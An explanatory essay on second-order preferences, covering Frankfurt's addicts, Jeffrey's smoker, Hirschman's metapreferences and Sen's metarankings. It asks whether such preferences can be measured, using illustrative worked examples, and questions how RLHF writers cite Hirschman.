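# Second-order preferences and whether they can be measured

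## Preferences, and preferences about them

A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. The usual example is a smoker who prefers to smoke but would rather not have that preference. Philosophers developed the idea in the early 1970s, and economists soon took it up, including Amartya Sen in 1977 and Albert Hirschman in 1984. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite Hirschman for the view that human preferences may be impossible to measure. That would be a problem for the field, because it trains its systems on people's judgements of what they prefer.

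### Preference, choice and answers

In everyday speech, a preference can be a liking, a priority or a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the word for a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Liking cigarettes is not a preference in this sense because it involves no comparison, but preferring a cigarette to a walk is. The evaluation is subjective because it belongs to a particular person, unlike the claim that walks are better for people than cigarettes. Enough of one person's comparisons together form a ranking of options.

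Logicians write X ≻ Y for "X is preferred to Y" and usually expect a ranking to obey a few rules. Asymmetry, the rule that whoever prefers X to Y does not also prefer Y to X, is part of what "prefer" means. Transitivity (if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z) is a common requirement of rationality, though philosophers have produced many counterexamples. Completeness, the rule that a person can compare any two options, often fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. Some of these gaps can be resolved in only one way once the person thinks about them, others in several ways, and a few not at all. An interviewer who insists on an answer will get one in all of these cases, so an answer alone does not prove that the person already had a preference.

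Nobody can directly observe how a person ranks options. Until around the start of the twentieth century, economists explained decisions by how much pleasure people expected from each option. Vilfredo Pareto then argued that there was no accurate way to measure this and that social scientists should consider only how people rank the options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have mostly not gone that far. They tend to treat a preference as a mental state and a choice as evidence of it.

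A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what a person chooses. If the smoker pays ten dollars for a pack, an economist infers that she preferred the pack to the money. The inference requires some consistency in her choices. If she takes X on a day when Y is available, she should not take Y on another day when X is available. She passes this test if she buys the same pack every morning, whatever she thinks of herself for doing it.

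A stated preference is a preference inferred from what a person says. Economists use stated preferences when there is no choice to observe, as with a park that hasn't been built yet. Their weakness is that people usually don't have to act on their answers. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to show or state their preferences, such as a survey, a price offer or a request to pick the better of two options. These procedures work most easily on things and actions, such as buying cigarettes, and less easily on a preference for not smoking, which no shop sells.

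### Frankfurt's three addicts

The modern discussion starts with the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt thought the will separates persons from other creatures, whereas the traditional answer was reason. Many animals have desires, and some even seem to deliberate, but only human beings appear able to want to have different desires from the ones they have.

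Course notes from Pomona College define a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the first-order desire that moves that person to act. In the notes, a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is the narrower desire for a certain first-order desire to be one's will, so that one acts on it rather than merely feeling it.

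Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a doctor who treats addicts. The doctor wants to crave the drug in order to know what the craving is like, but does not want to take it. Lecture notes from MIT give another example, in which someone would like to feel the desire to give all their money away but thinks it would be terrible to actually do it. Both people have a second-order desire without the matching volition. Frankfurt held that only the volition is essential to being a person.

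The rest of the argument uses three drug addicts as examples. The unwilling addict desires both to take the drug and to stay off it. He wants the second desire to prevail, but the first moves him to act. He can sensibly complain that he takes the drug against his will, because he wanted the desire that moved him to be powerless. The wanton addict "does not care about his will", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. Wantons may be clever about getting what they want, but they have no view about which of their desires should move them. Frankfurt counted all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons.

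The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. Frankfurt concludes that this addict takes the drug freely but does not have free will. The craving would have moved him whether or not he approved of it, so, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains, it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether this is a good account of freedom, and Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is just one more desire. The measurement problem remains whoever is right, because an observer who only counts doses cannot tell apart the addict who wants to be rid of the desire, the addict who is glad of it and the wanton, who has never thought about it.

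### Jeffrey's smoker

Frankfurt wrote about desires. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey applied the idea to preferences in "Preference among Preferences", a 1974 article that he revised for the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision* (1983). In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, Ji (2025) credits Jeffrey with the first formal illustration of a second-order preference, which uses the example of the smoker.

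Let S stand for smoking and A for abstaining. The smoker's first-order preference is

S ≻ A

and her second-order preference is

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A).

In words, she prefers smoking to abstaining (S ≻ A), but she would rather prefer abstaining to smoking (A ≻ S). These preferences are consistent, because asymmetry only rules out holding both S ≻ A and A ≻ S, and she holds just the first. A ≻ S is one of the items she ranks in her second-order preference, much as people can rank winning the lottery without having won it. Jeffrey could write this down because, in his version of decision theory, people rank propositions, meaning statements that are true or false, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition.

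It helps to see how one consistent person could arrive at both preferences. Suppose the smoker ranks three situations, best first:

1. She abstains, and prefers abstaining.
2. She smokes, and prefers smoking.
3. She abstains, and all the while prefers smoking.

This morning she prefers to smoke and cannot change that preference before lunch. Only the second and third situations are open to her, so she smokes. If she had a pill that would change the preference, she could choose between the first situation and the second, and she would take the pill. Both choices follow from the same ranking, which contains no cycle.

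Jeffrey's smoker can be consistent, but only if she cares about something besides whether she smokes, such as being spared the craving. If smoking were all she cared about, then by her own ranking the preference that leads to smoking would be the better one to have, and she would have no reason to want to lose it. Anyone who wants to measure her second-order preference will eventually have to ask what her reason is.

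Moving from desires to preferences also slightly changes what is being discussed. Frankfurt's second-order desires are about a state of mind, whereas Ji uses "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it. People can behave as they want to and still have a desire they want to lose. In Ji's example, a killer who has decided not to kill may still wish the desire to kill would go away. Similarly, if a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes quits but craves them for ten years, she has got what she wanted on Ji's reading but not on Frankfurt's.

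### What it is easily confused with

Suppose that in March the smoker prefers to smoke, and in June she prefers not to. She has changed her mind, and she may have done so without thinking about her own preferences. She has a second-order preference if, in March, she prefers to smoke and also wants to lose that preference. Changes of mind and second-order preferences are easiest to confuse when someone switches back and forth. At midnight she prefers not to smoke the next day, and at eight in the morning she prefers to smoke. Both are first-order preferences about whether to smoke that day.

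Being torn does not require a second-order preference either. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to climb the stairs without wheezing, but both are desires about things to do. Even a wanton can have conflicting desires, according to the MIT notes. The wanton does not care which of them wins. Ji cites a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which someone turns down a piece of cake. The refusal may be only a compromise between two conflicting first-order desires, rather than the result of a higher-order desire to lose weight. The same may be true when someone turns down a cigarette at a party.

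People also have preferences about what other people prefer. Parents, for example, may wish their child preferred homework to television. Ji's model is designed to cover such cases. It splits the decision-maker into Bob, who chooses, and Amy, who judges Bob's preferences, though the two may be the same person. In Ji's example about dirty dishes, Amy is upset because the dishes are not done, because her husband chose not to do them, or because he dislikes doing them even when he does them willingly. None of these is a preference about her own preferences, which is what the smoker has. The difference matters in an interview, because a woman who says "Nobody should want to smoke" may be expressing a hope about teenagers and be content with her own habit.

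Saying that the second-order preference is what the smoker *really* wants is a further claim. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, discusses Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Many people feel that the craving is not part of Sandra's true self, but Knobe argues that her second-order desire does not explain that intuition. If Knobe is right, good evidence that someone has a second-order preference would not settle whether it should prevail over the first-order one.

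### What would count as evidence

What evidence, then, could show that a person has a second-order preference, and how strong it is? Watching the smoker choose between smoking and abstaining is not enough, and Ji's model gives a formal reason. It concerns an agent who cares only about the act of choosing, and it values the act of choosing option x from a menu A at

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v scores the options by the ranking the agent thinks she ideally ought to have, and r(A) is the reference option, the one on the menu against which she judges her choice. Suppose v gives abstaining 1 and smoking 0. If smoking is the reference, abstaining is worth 1 and smoking 0, so she can take some pride in abstaining. If abstaining is the reference, abstaining is worth 0 and smoking −1, so she would feel guilty for smoking but take no pride in abstaining. In both cases, abstaining is worth exactly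 1 more than smoking. As long as the menu stays the same, the reference term is a constant and drops out of every comparison, so her choices look just like those of someone with an ordinary preference for abstaining. Real people's choices are even harder to interpret, because people care about the cigarette itself as well as what kind of person choosing it would make them.

Heyman (2017) bases a test of free will on Frankfurt's definition. Addicts pass if they do not want to desire drugs and then succeed in no longer craving them. Many cases should be available, since Heyman reports that dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after about four to six years. But the test cannot detect second-order preferences on its own. Someone must first establish that the addict did not want the desire, because a craving that fades is equally good evidence of a simple change in taste. Frankfurt's unwilling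 addict would also fail the test because he still craves the drug, even though he is a clear example of someone with the second-order volition.

Strength raises a difficulty of its own, since a ranking gives only an order. In 1980 the Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén suggested a way round this, which Ji reconstructs. A patient likes orange juice best, then grape juice, then water, then gasoline. Brain surgery is about to destroy either the ability to tell water from gasoline or the ability to tell the two juices apart, and the surgeon asks which to save. The patient keeps water over gasoline, obviously. Halldén's rule is that a preference is more worth keeping the further apart its two options are in value, and coin tosses can reveal the distance. If the patient would rather toss a coin for water or grape juice than toss one for orange juice or gasoline, then

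v(water) + v(grape) > v(orange) + v(gasoline),

and moving two terms across gives

v(water) − v(gasoline) > v(orange) − v(grape).

So any experimenter could compare two of the patient's preferences by offering a choice between two gambles, using something safer than gasoline. But this works only for preferences the patient already has, and Ji objects that it relies on the assumption that those are the ones worth having. For the smoker, the coin toss would have to measure the value of a preference she lacks.

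## What Hirschman argued, and what is attributed to him

Halldén's coin toss compares preferences that a person already has, whereas the economist Albert Hirschman looked for second-order preferences in the moments when people change what they choose. Hirschman worked at the Institute for Advanced Study and was well known for *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how dissatisfied customers and members can leave or complain. He published "Against Parsimony" in two shorter versions in May 1984 and a longer one in 1985.

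Economists sought parsimony, or few assumptions, by assuming a self-interested individual who adds up costs and benefits and then chooses. Hirschman (1985) argued in *Against Parsimony* that this was too simple even as an account of consumption and production. He proposed three complications, the first of which was second-order preferences. He borrowed the idea from Sen and Frankfurt, who had developed it independently of each other, according to a review essay in Partisan Review (1984). Translations of the longer version later appeared in Portuguese, as *Contra a parcimônia*, and in Spanish, as *Contra la simplicidad* (2013).

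### From stepping back to changing course

Economists had traditionally dealt only with the preferences that people reveal when they buy things. Hirschman argues that people can step back from their wants and ask whether they really want to have them. If the answer is no, they have formed a metapreference (his word for a second-order preference) that differs from the preference they act on.

Hirschman argues that we can be certain metapreferences exist only through changes in what people actually choose. He had already made the point in *Shifting Involvements* (1982), and in the essay he supports it with two extreme cases. In the first, a person's two levels of preference always agree, so she is at peace with herself whatever she chooses, and her metapreference hardly exists separately from her preference. In the second, the two levels always conflict, and the person always acts against his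 better judgement. His metapreference then has no effect, and one begins to doubt that it exists.

That leaves people who act against their better judgement for a while and then stop. Hirschman's argument requires only that this happen occasionally. He says little about how people stop, except that the struggle goes on inside a person and involves advances, retreats and all sorts of tricks. He leaves that subject to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was writing about it at the time.

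In the longer version of the essay, Hirschman calls the situation of a buyer who is always in conflict a "tie-in purchase". Bianchi (2015), in *Disappointment and Public action*, quotes his explanation that, along with the goods, "the consumer insists on acquiring unhappiness, regret, and guilt over having preferred it". Normally the seller imposes a tie-in, for example by refusing to sell a printer without ink, but nobody forces this buyer to take the second item.

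The remark is a joke, but it also shows how easily an economist can do without second-order preferences. If guilt comes with every pack, a smoker who keeps buying packs prefers a cigarette with guilt to no cigarette and no guilt. That is an ordinary first-order preference for a bundle. But the guilt still needs explaining. She may feel guilty about the smoke in the kitchen, about breaking a promise to her daughter, or about being someone who wants cigarettes this much. Only guilt about wanting cigarettes involves a preference about her preferences.

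### Two smokers with the same receipts

Suppose Anna and Maria each buy a pack every morning for ten dollars. Each would stop if the price reached fifteen. When the shop runs a two-for-one offer, both take it. Anna likes smoking and is happy to be a smoker. Maria likes it too, and wishes she didn't. Maria therefore has both preferences of Jeffrey's smoker. Anna shares the first, S ≻ A, but her second-order preference is the reverse of Maria's:

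(S ≻ A) ≻ (A ≻ S).

An economist can learn a lot from the shop's records about the preference the two women share, but nothing about the preferences on which they differ. More records would not help as long as both women respond the same way to every price and offer.

We can't tell from a choice at one moment whether someone is content with it or conflicted about it, so Hirschman is right to look at what happens over time. If Maria stops smoking next year and Anna doesn't, we will then have a difference in their behavior to explain.

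He is less convincing about the shadow. Anna's approval of her habit doesn't change what she buys, but it could affect other choices. If both women were offered the pill imagined earlier for Jeffrey's smoker, Maria would take it and Anna would refuse it. Anna's second-order preference therefore has consequences of its own, even though it agrees with her first-order preference. It looks like a shadow because shops sell cigarettes but not the pill.

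### Tastes and values

People also change their preferences without reflecting on them. An advertisement persuades a shopper to switch from apples to pears, and next month another persuades him to switch back. Hirschman uses Frankfurt's word "wanton" for such changes, which are impulsive, haphazard and usually small. He thought the word suited ordinary usage, since a wanton murder is one committed for no good reason or, as he puts it, one not preceded by a metapreference for homicide.

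In a reflective change, a person first forms a metapreference that conflicts with how she has been choosing, and only then chooses differently. Hirschman regards this as typically a change in her values rather than her tastes. He treats the Latin maxim *de gustibus non est disputandum* ("there is no arguing about tastes") as almost a definition of a taste. Once people argue about a preference, with others or with themselves, it stops being a taste and becomes a value.

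That seems too quick. Maria may argue with herself about smoking for twenty years without her craving becoming a value. If the argument has produced a value, it is her disapproval of the craving. Bianchi has a related complaint, that Hirschman makes it harder to understand how a person gets from one level to the other by treating ordinary preferences as tastes that nobody can dispute. Bianchi thinks people can argue about tastes too, because curiosity and new experiences give them reasons to revise what they like.

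Hirschman used the distinction to argue against Gary Becker, the Chicago economist who applied economic reasoning to crime, the family and many other subjects. In 1957 Becker had attributed discriminatory hiring to a "taste for discrimination", and in 1965 Harry Johnson had similarly explained rising protectionism as a taste for nationalism. Hirschman objected that calling these things tastes discourages any serious effort to understand them, when they are strongly held values that are hard to change. He also thought it encourages the illusion that making discrimination more expensive is the only policy needed.

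Pollution is another of his examples. Economists tended to favour charging companies for what they emit, and legislators resisted relying on charges alone. Hirschman had some sympathy with the legislators. A charge puts a price on polluting but takes the company's inclination to pollute as fixed. When legislators forbid pollution, they also declare it wrong, which may reduce the inclination itself. In economic terms, the charge moves the company along its demand curve, while the law may shift the curve.

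Whether a preference is a taste or a value affects how a measurement of it can be used. If an employer's prejudice is a taste, an economist can estimate how much profit he will give up to indulge it and calculate a fine large enough to stop him. If it is a value, the estimate holds only until he changes his mind, and the law that imposes the fine may help change it.

George Stigler and Becker had gone further in 1977, in an article that took the Latin tag as its title. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody, and proposed to explain every change in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Hirschman granted that if all changes of preference were capricious changes of taste, economists would lose little by ignoring them. But he thought Stigler and Becker had overlooked people who change their values after reflection.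 Their analysis of beneficial and harmful addiction, for example, took a person's demand for music or heroin as given. Hirschman replied to their title that there *is* arguing about values. Later experiments give him some support. *"Good and Bad" (not "Good or Bad")* (Hargreaves Heap, 2016) reports evidence that preferences change under reflection.

Economists can answer this by modelling both tastes and values in terms of preferences and costs. Cserne argues that this can be done without intellectual dishonesty, and that scholars of law and economics have done it for some time. On this approach, Maria's guilt is simply a moral cost on top of the ten dollars. But Cserne also has doubts about treating value judgements as mere preferences or moral costs, and the essay in Partisan Review explains what such a model leaves out. If a person's ideals are just some of her preferences, she cannot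 fall short of her ideals by giving in to her preferences, and it makes no sense for her to try to bring her preferences into line with her ideals. Yet Maria thinks she falls short of her ideals in this way every morning, and she hopes one day to bring her preferences into line with them.

A model with moral costs may predict what Maria buys as well as Hirschman's does, but it describes her complaint less well.

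### What later writers say he said

Some people who train AI systems now cite Hirschman's essay. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) examine the assumptions behind training language models on people's comparisons of model outputs. One assumption is that all preferences can be quantified and measured. They report that a minority of economists disagree and think preferences, if they exist at all, are "prohibitively difficult to measure", because people have preferences over their own preferences and over each other's. Hirschman is the only economist they cite for this. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the same training method, gives a shorter version that goes further. It credits Hirschman with the point that people have preferences over their preferences, "so preferences may be unmeasurable".

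Hirschman's discussion of metapreferences contains the first half of the lecture's sentence but not the second. He never says there that preferences are unmeasurable or too difficult to measure. His remark about certainty concerns whether second-order preferences exist. He raises no comparable doubt about first-order preferences, which he describes in the usual way as the ones people reveal when they buy goods and services. He refers back to page 71 of *Shifting Involvements* for the same remark about certainty.

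The part about other people's preferences isn't Hirschman's either. Lambert and colleagues describe a view on which individual preferences are always embedded in larger social relations, so the accuracy of any model of them depends on the context. That may well be true, but Hirschman says his point has nothing to do, at least at first, with how culture shapes people's tastes. He starts from one person's ability to step back from her own wants.

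Hirschman did think that some things resist calculation. In the next part of the essay, he writes that people spend much of their lives pursuing truth, beauty, justice, love or salvation, and that nobody can predict whether they will succeed. He argues that weighing costs against benefits makes no sense in such cases, partly because the effort already feels like part of the achievement. This is the closest he comes in the essay to saying that something cannot be measured, but the argument is about the results of what people do, and it would apply equally to a composer with no second-order preferences.

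Hirschman wanted economists to take second-order preferences seriously because they would help to explain changes in behaviour that prices and incomes could not. He thought changes in people's values, and their effects on behaviour, deserved to be explored. This purpose is nearly the opposite of the one the lecture's summary suggests.

### The argument for unmeasurability

Hirschman did not draw this conclusion, but it could still be right, and there is one way to argue for it from what he did say.

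1. People have preferences about their own preferences, and the two levels can conflict.
2. What a person chooses at one time does not show whether they conflict.
3. A change in what the person chooses can show it, but many people never change.
4. Nothing except choice can show it.
5. So there are many people about whom nobody can find out whether the two levels conflict. (From 2, 3 and 4.)
6. To measure someone's preferences, one has to find this out.
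7. So there are many people whose preferences nobody can measure. (From 5 and 6.)

Hirschman holds the first two premises and the first half of the third, and the rest of the third is hard to deny. The sixth is largely a decision about what counts as measuring. Someone who wants to know what would be good for Maria probably can't reject it, but someone who only wants to know how many packs the shop will sell next week can, because Anna and Maria will buy the same number.

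Of the extra premises, the fourth is the one the argument needs. Hirschman did not state it, but it is easy to confuse with his claim that only changes in choice can make us *certain* that second-order preferences exist. Measurement rarely requires certainty. Doctors are seldom certain how much pain a patient is in, but they still ask and adjust the dose to the answer. The fourth premise follows from Hirschman's claim only if everything besides choice is worthless as evidence, and he gives no argument for that. His own account suggests the opposite, because if people argue about their values with others as well as with themselves, other people can hear what they say.

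The best reason for accepting the fourth premise is that people can easily say things they don't mean. Smokers know that they are supposed to want to quit, and Anna may tell her doctor that she does just to end the conversation. This is a good reason to distrust any single answer, but it doesn't show that answers carry no information. If smokers who say they wish they didn't want cigarettes later quit more often than smokers who say they are content, their answers help predict who will quit, and researchers can measure how much.

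The fourth premise is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If only choices count as evidence, it is unclear why we should suppose that a smoker who has never changed and never will has a hidden conflict that measurement misses. A defender could reply that the choices of people who did quit also showed no sign of conflict beforehand, so some current smokers are presumably like them. This is a fair reply, but it supports only an estimate of how common such conflicts are. It also assumes that those people quit because of a second-order preference, which their choices alone don't establish.

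### When people never change, or change for other reasons

If Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug every time, Hirschman would begin to doubt his second-order preference, which seems unfair. Suppose two patients are equally unhappy about wanting heroin, but one has a mild dependence and quits, while the other has a severe one and never does. By Hirschman's criterion, we can be certain only about the first patient's second-order preference, although the patients differ in how strong their cravings are and not in what they want to want. Or suppose a smoker who would have managed to quit at sixty dies in a road accident at fifty-nine. Her death doesn't change the fact that she wanted to lose her desire to smoke.

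Hirschman can be read more generously. He writes that occasional success is essential to validate the *concept* of a metapreference. If this means only that somebody has to succeed now and then, the people who quit show that metapreferences exist, and the unwilling addict may have one too, so he need not be imagining his conflict. This reading doesn't help much with measurement, because other people's success doesn't show what this addict wants.

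People can also end a conflict without changing their observable choices. Suppose Maria decides at seventy, after much reflection, that she has worried long enough and may as well enjoy her cigarettes. Her second-order preference has reversed, but she still buys a pack every morning.

Conversely, people can change what they choose without having any preference about their preferences. Anna, who has never wished to be different, might quit smoking because the price of cigarettes goes up to fifteen dollars, because a doctor shows her a scan of her lungs that changes what she believes about smoking, or because at sixty-five she finds that cigarettes make her cough. Bianchi's summary of Hirschman's view, that changes in behaviour reveal a gap between preference and metapreference, is therefore too strong.

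Some invented figures show how the two problems combine. Take a town with 1,000 smokers, half of whom wish they didn't want to smoke. Suppose that 10 per cent of these conflicted smokers quit within a year, and 5 per cent of the contented ones. That makes 50 conflicted quitters and 25 contented ones, so the probability that a given quitter was conflicted is

50 / (50 + 25) ≈ 0.67.

Among those still smoking, 450 are conflicted and 475 are contented, so the probability for one of them is

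450 / (450 + 475) ≈ 0.49.

Before the year began, the probability was 0.50 for everyone. Quitting raises it to two thirds, so it is useful but far from conclusive evidence. A year of not quitting barely changes the probability. With these figures, Hirschman would be right to look for changes, but he should infer little if he finds none.

He can exclude Anna by counting a change as reflective only if a metapreference that conflicted with the old preference came first, because she never had one. But this makes the argument circular. The change was supposed to make us certain that the metapreference existed, and now we have to know that it existed before we can tell whether the change was reflective.

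In *Shifting Involvements*, Hirschman argues that the two kinds of cause usually work together, which makes the circle harder to escape. The book describes people who swing between private life and politics. One of them, as Partisan Review describes him, is the contented American homeowner of the 1950s, who enjoyed his new gadgets and believed he was living as one should. When the gadgets became dull, he began to wonder what the point was, and he was ready for a new set of preferences and a new metapreference to approve of them. Something still has to trigger the change in what he does. In a passage that Bianchi quotes, Hirschman says that accounts of such decisions often combine "preexisting doubts and unease" with some catalytic event. According to a review in the London Review of Books, the second-order preference changes first, and the preference that guides action follows once something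 precipitates it.

A rise in the price of cigarettes could easily be what prompts Maria to quit. Suppose the price rises to fifteen dollars and both women quit in the same week. Maria had been waiting for a reason to quit and Anna just doesn't want to pay that much, but their purchase records are identical. If the price then fell and Anna started smoking again but Maria didn't, that would be some evidence of a difference between them. This test could still mislead, because Anna may have lost her taste for cigarettes after a few months without them, and Maria may relapse at a party.

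A change in choice also doesn't show which of the two preferences the person would stand by. The London Review of Books compares Hirschman's characters to someone who prefers Paris when in London and London when in Paris. A record of this traveller's journeys would contain many changes in choice, but it would not show which city, if either, the traveller wants to prefer.

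## Deciding what exactly is to be measured

Suppose an interviewer stops Maria outside the shop and she says, "I wish I didn't want to smoke." She could mean several things by this, although it sounds clear enough to write down and count. Good evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

### What Maria might mean

Maria may be tired of the craving, or she may want to stop acting on it. Her choice between two imaginary tablets would show which. A craving tablet removes her desire to smoke, but she carries on smoking out of habit. A willpower tablet leaves the craving just as strong but stops it from making her smoke. She will take the craving tablet if she only wants to be rid of a desire, and the willpower tablet if she has a second-order volition in Frankfurt's sense. The pill in the earlier sections changes her preference altogether, so we could not tell from her taking it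 which of the two she wanted.

A volition is also harder to record, because it concerns what will move Maria on a particular occasion. In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, the economist João Ferreira separates the judgements people make about their past choices from the volitions they form before choosing, and points out that volitions demand far more data. An interviewer can collect a year's worth of Maria's judgements in one sitting, but would have to ask about her volitions before each choice, every morning before the shop opens.

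Maria may also mean that smoking isn't worth doing, which is a judgement about smoking and not about her desires. Gary Watson thought such judgements came first. In 1975 he objected that Frankfurt's second-order volition is just one more desire. He argued instead that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires they would like to win. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. The player wants the urge to fail because he sees nothing good in the act, and he can judge that without consulting a desire about his desires.

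If Watson is right, an interviewer can ask "Is smoking worth it?", which is a much easier question than "Do you want to want to smoke?" But someone can make the value judgement without having the second-order preference. Maria, for example, may think smoking isn't worth it and still be quite happy to be someone who does the odd foolish thing.

In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis defined valuing as desiring to desire. In a passage that Ferreira quotes, Lewis describes a thoughtful addict who desires his euphoric daze and hates himself for desiring it. The addict has no desire for an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he desires to desire it, so Lewis concludes that he values sobriety. On this account, anyone who measures second-order desires is measuring values. But Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to crave the drug to understand his patients, does not value the drug. The definition works only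 for desires that people want for their own sake, so the interviewer has to find out why Maria wants hers changed.

Maria's wish not to want cigarettes may be a matter of convenience. Ferreira mentions someone who likes champagne but would prefer not to. If he objects only to the price, his wish will disappear once he can get champagne for free. An interviewer can test for this by changing the circumstances in the question: "Suppose cigarettes were free and harmless. Would you still rather not want them?" Many smokers would probably say no, even though smokers are the usual example of people with second-order preferences. A wish that depends on Maria's health is still real, and she would still take the pill tomorrow, but a measurement of that wish would be out of date if someone invented a harmless cigarette.

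### Ranking the rankings

Economists had traditionally given each person a single preference ordering and expected it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, sum up her idea of what should be done, and describe her actual choices. Amartya Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). He thought a person with no use for these distinctions must be a bit of a fool, hence the title of his article, *Rational Fools* (1977).

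Sen proposed to rank the rankings themselves. Let X be a set of options, and let Y be the set of all the ways of ranking them. A metaranking is a ranking of the members of Y. Sen illustrates this with four rankings of the same actions:

- A orders the actions by the person's own welfare, including the pleasure and pain she takes in what happens to others.
- B orders them by her welfare with that sympathy left out.
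- C is the order that her actual choices follow.
- M is the order that her morality recommends.

A moral metaranking might order these M, C, A, B from best to worst. She would then fall short of her morality but behave better than if she pursued only her own welfare. Someone who knew only that M came top would miss this.

Sen noted that people can rank preference rankings on other grounds, such as political priorities or class interests. They can also rank them by which preferences they would like to have, as when someone wishes he liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. Only this last kind of ranking captures Maria's second-order preference. An interviewer who asks which ranking would be "best" to have, without saying in what respect, may get moral opinions from one respondent and private wishes from the next. Frankfurt insisted that the two can differ, since a person may form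 second-order volitions capriciously and on no moral basis.

The word "metapreference" can blur the same distinction. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, formalises part of Sen's criticism by giving each person a self-centred ranking and a reasoned one. If someone chooses x over y, an observer cannot tell whether x was higher in the self-centred ranking, the reasoned one, or both. This point about choices is sound, but the reasoned ranking orders x and y themselves, so it is not a ranking of rankings. Silva-Leander also defines meta-preferences as shared by the members of a group, which would exclude Maria's private wish to like opera. In addition, Silva-Leander assumes that a person whose two rankings put the options in opposite orders will choose both, which Maria can't do with smoking and abstaining. Silva-Leander allows for other assumptions, and if Maria has to pick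 one option, her choice is also compatible with opposite rankings.

How much would it take to measure a whole metaranking? Give Maria three options: smoking (S), nicotine gum (G) and abstaining from both (A). If we leave out ties, she can rank them in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways:

S ≻ G ≻ A

S ≻ A ≻ G

G ≻ S ≻ A

G ≻ A ≻ S

A ≻ G ≻ S

A ≻ S ≻ G

A strict metaranking puts these six lines in order, and there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to do that. If we add a fourth option, such as a cigar, there are 24 rankings and 24! ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ metarankings.

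The task is less hopeless than these figures suggest, because a well-chosen question can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. If Maria compares two rankings at a time and never contradicts herself, it takes at least ten comparisons to be sure of identifying her metaranking among the 720. The minimum rises to 80 for four options, which would take a long afternoon, and to 661 for five.

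The bigger obstacle is that the questions are hard to answer. Few people can say whether they would rather be someone who ranks gum first, smoking second and abstaining third, or someone who ranks smoking first, abstaining second and gum third. Maria, for example, has never thought about it. Sen did not expect metarankings to be complete, and in practice an interviewer can elicit only parts of one.

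Some fragments are worth much more than others. To find out whether Maria is content, the interviewer needs only to compare the ranking she has now with the other five. To find out whether she would rather prefer abstaining to smoking, the interviewer can keep gum in the same place and swap the other two options, which takes three comparisons:

A ≻ G ≻ S against S ≻ G ≻ A

A ≻ S ≻ G against S ≻ A ≻ G

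G ≻ A ≻ S against G ≻ S ≻ A

If Maria favours the left-hand ranking each time, 90 of the 720 metarankings remain, and what the interviewer wanted to know is the same in all 90. She may have no view on the last pair, since someone who always has gum in her bag may not care how she ranks the alternatives to it. If she adds that A ≻ G ≻ S is the ranking she would most like to have, 30 metarankings remain. These differ in how they order the rankings she doesn't particularly want, which the interviewer can ignore unless it turns out that she can't adopt her favourite.

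Comparisons of rankings can also show the strength of a preference. Sen compared the method to police asking which of two photographs looks more like a suspect. Suppose S ≻ G ≻ A is the true order of Maria's welfare. Swapping the top two gives G ≻ S ≻ A, and swapping the bottom two gives S ≻ A ≻ G. If Maria says that S ≻ A ≻ G is closer to the truth, the gap between smoking and gum must be wider than the gap between gum and abstaining, because reversing a strong preference moves the ranking further from the truth than reversing a weak one. An interviewer could ask similar questions about the ranking she would like to have, which Halldén's coin tosses could not measure, but Maria can only imagine having that ranking. Sen accepted that his scheme needs introspection and conversation, since choices reveal at most the ranking he labelled C.

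### By whose standard?

When Maria compares her present preference with another, she has to judge two ways of living, and she could judge them from the point of view of either preference. A year without cigarettes looks miserable to her now, but it might look rather pleasant if she had stopped wanting them.

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who choose the worldview from which they will judge their experiences. In choosing, these people give some weight to the worldview they hold now and some to the one they expect to hold. The weights depend on a trait that the economists call mindset flexibility. In the simplest version, which Bernheim and colleagues use in their proofs, a person picks the new worldview that gives the highest value of

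(1 − λ) × U(new worldview, action) + λ × U(current worldview, action).

The action is the one she would take under the new worldview, and U is how good that action looks from a given worldview. The weight on her current worldview is λ, a number between 0 and 1, so a flexible person has a low λ.

Here are some invented scores for Maria.

| Worldview | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's present one | 6 | 2 |
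| A contented non-smoker's | 1 | 8 |

If she keeps her present worldview, she smokes, and both terms of the formula use the score of 6, so the total is 6. If she adopts the non-smoker's worldview, she abstains, and the total is

8(1 − λ) + 2λ = 8 − 6λ.

This is more than 6 when λ is below one third. With λ = 0.2 the total is 6.8 and she would change. With λ = 0.5 it is 5 and she would stay as she is.

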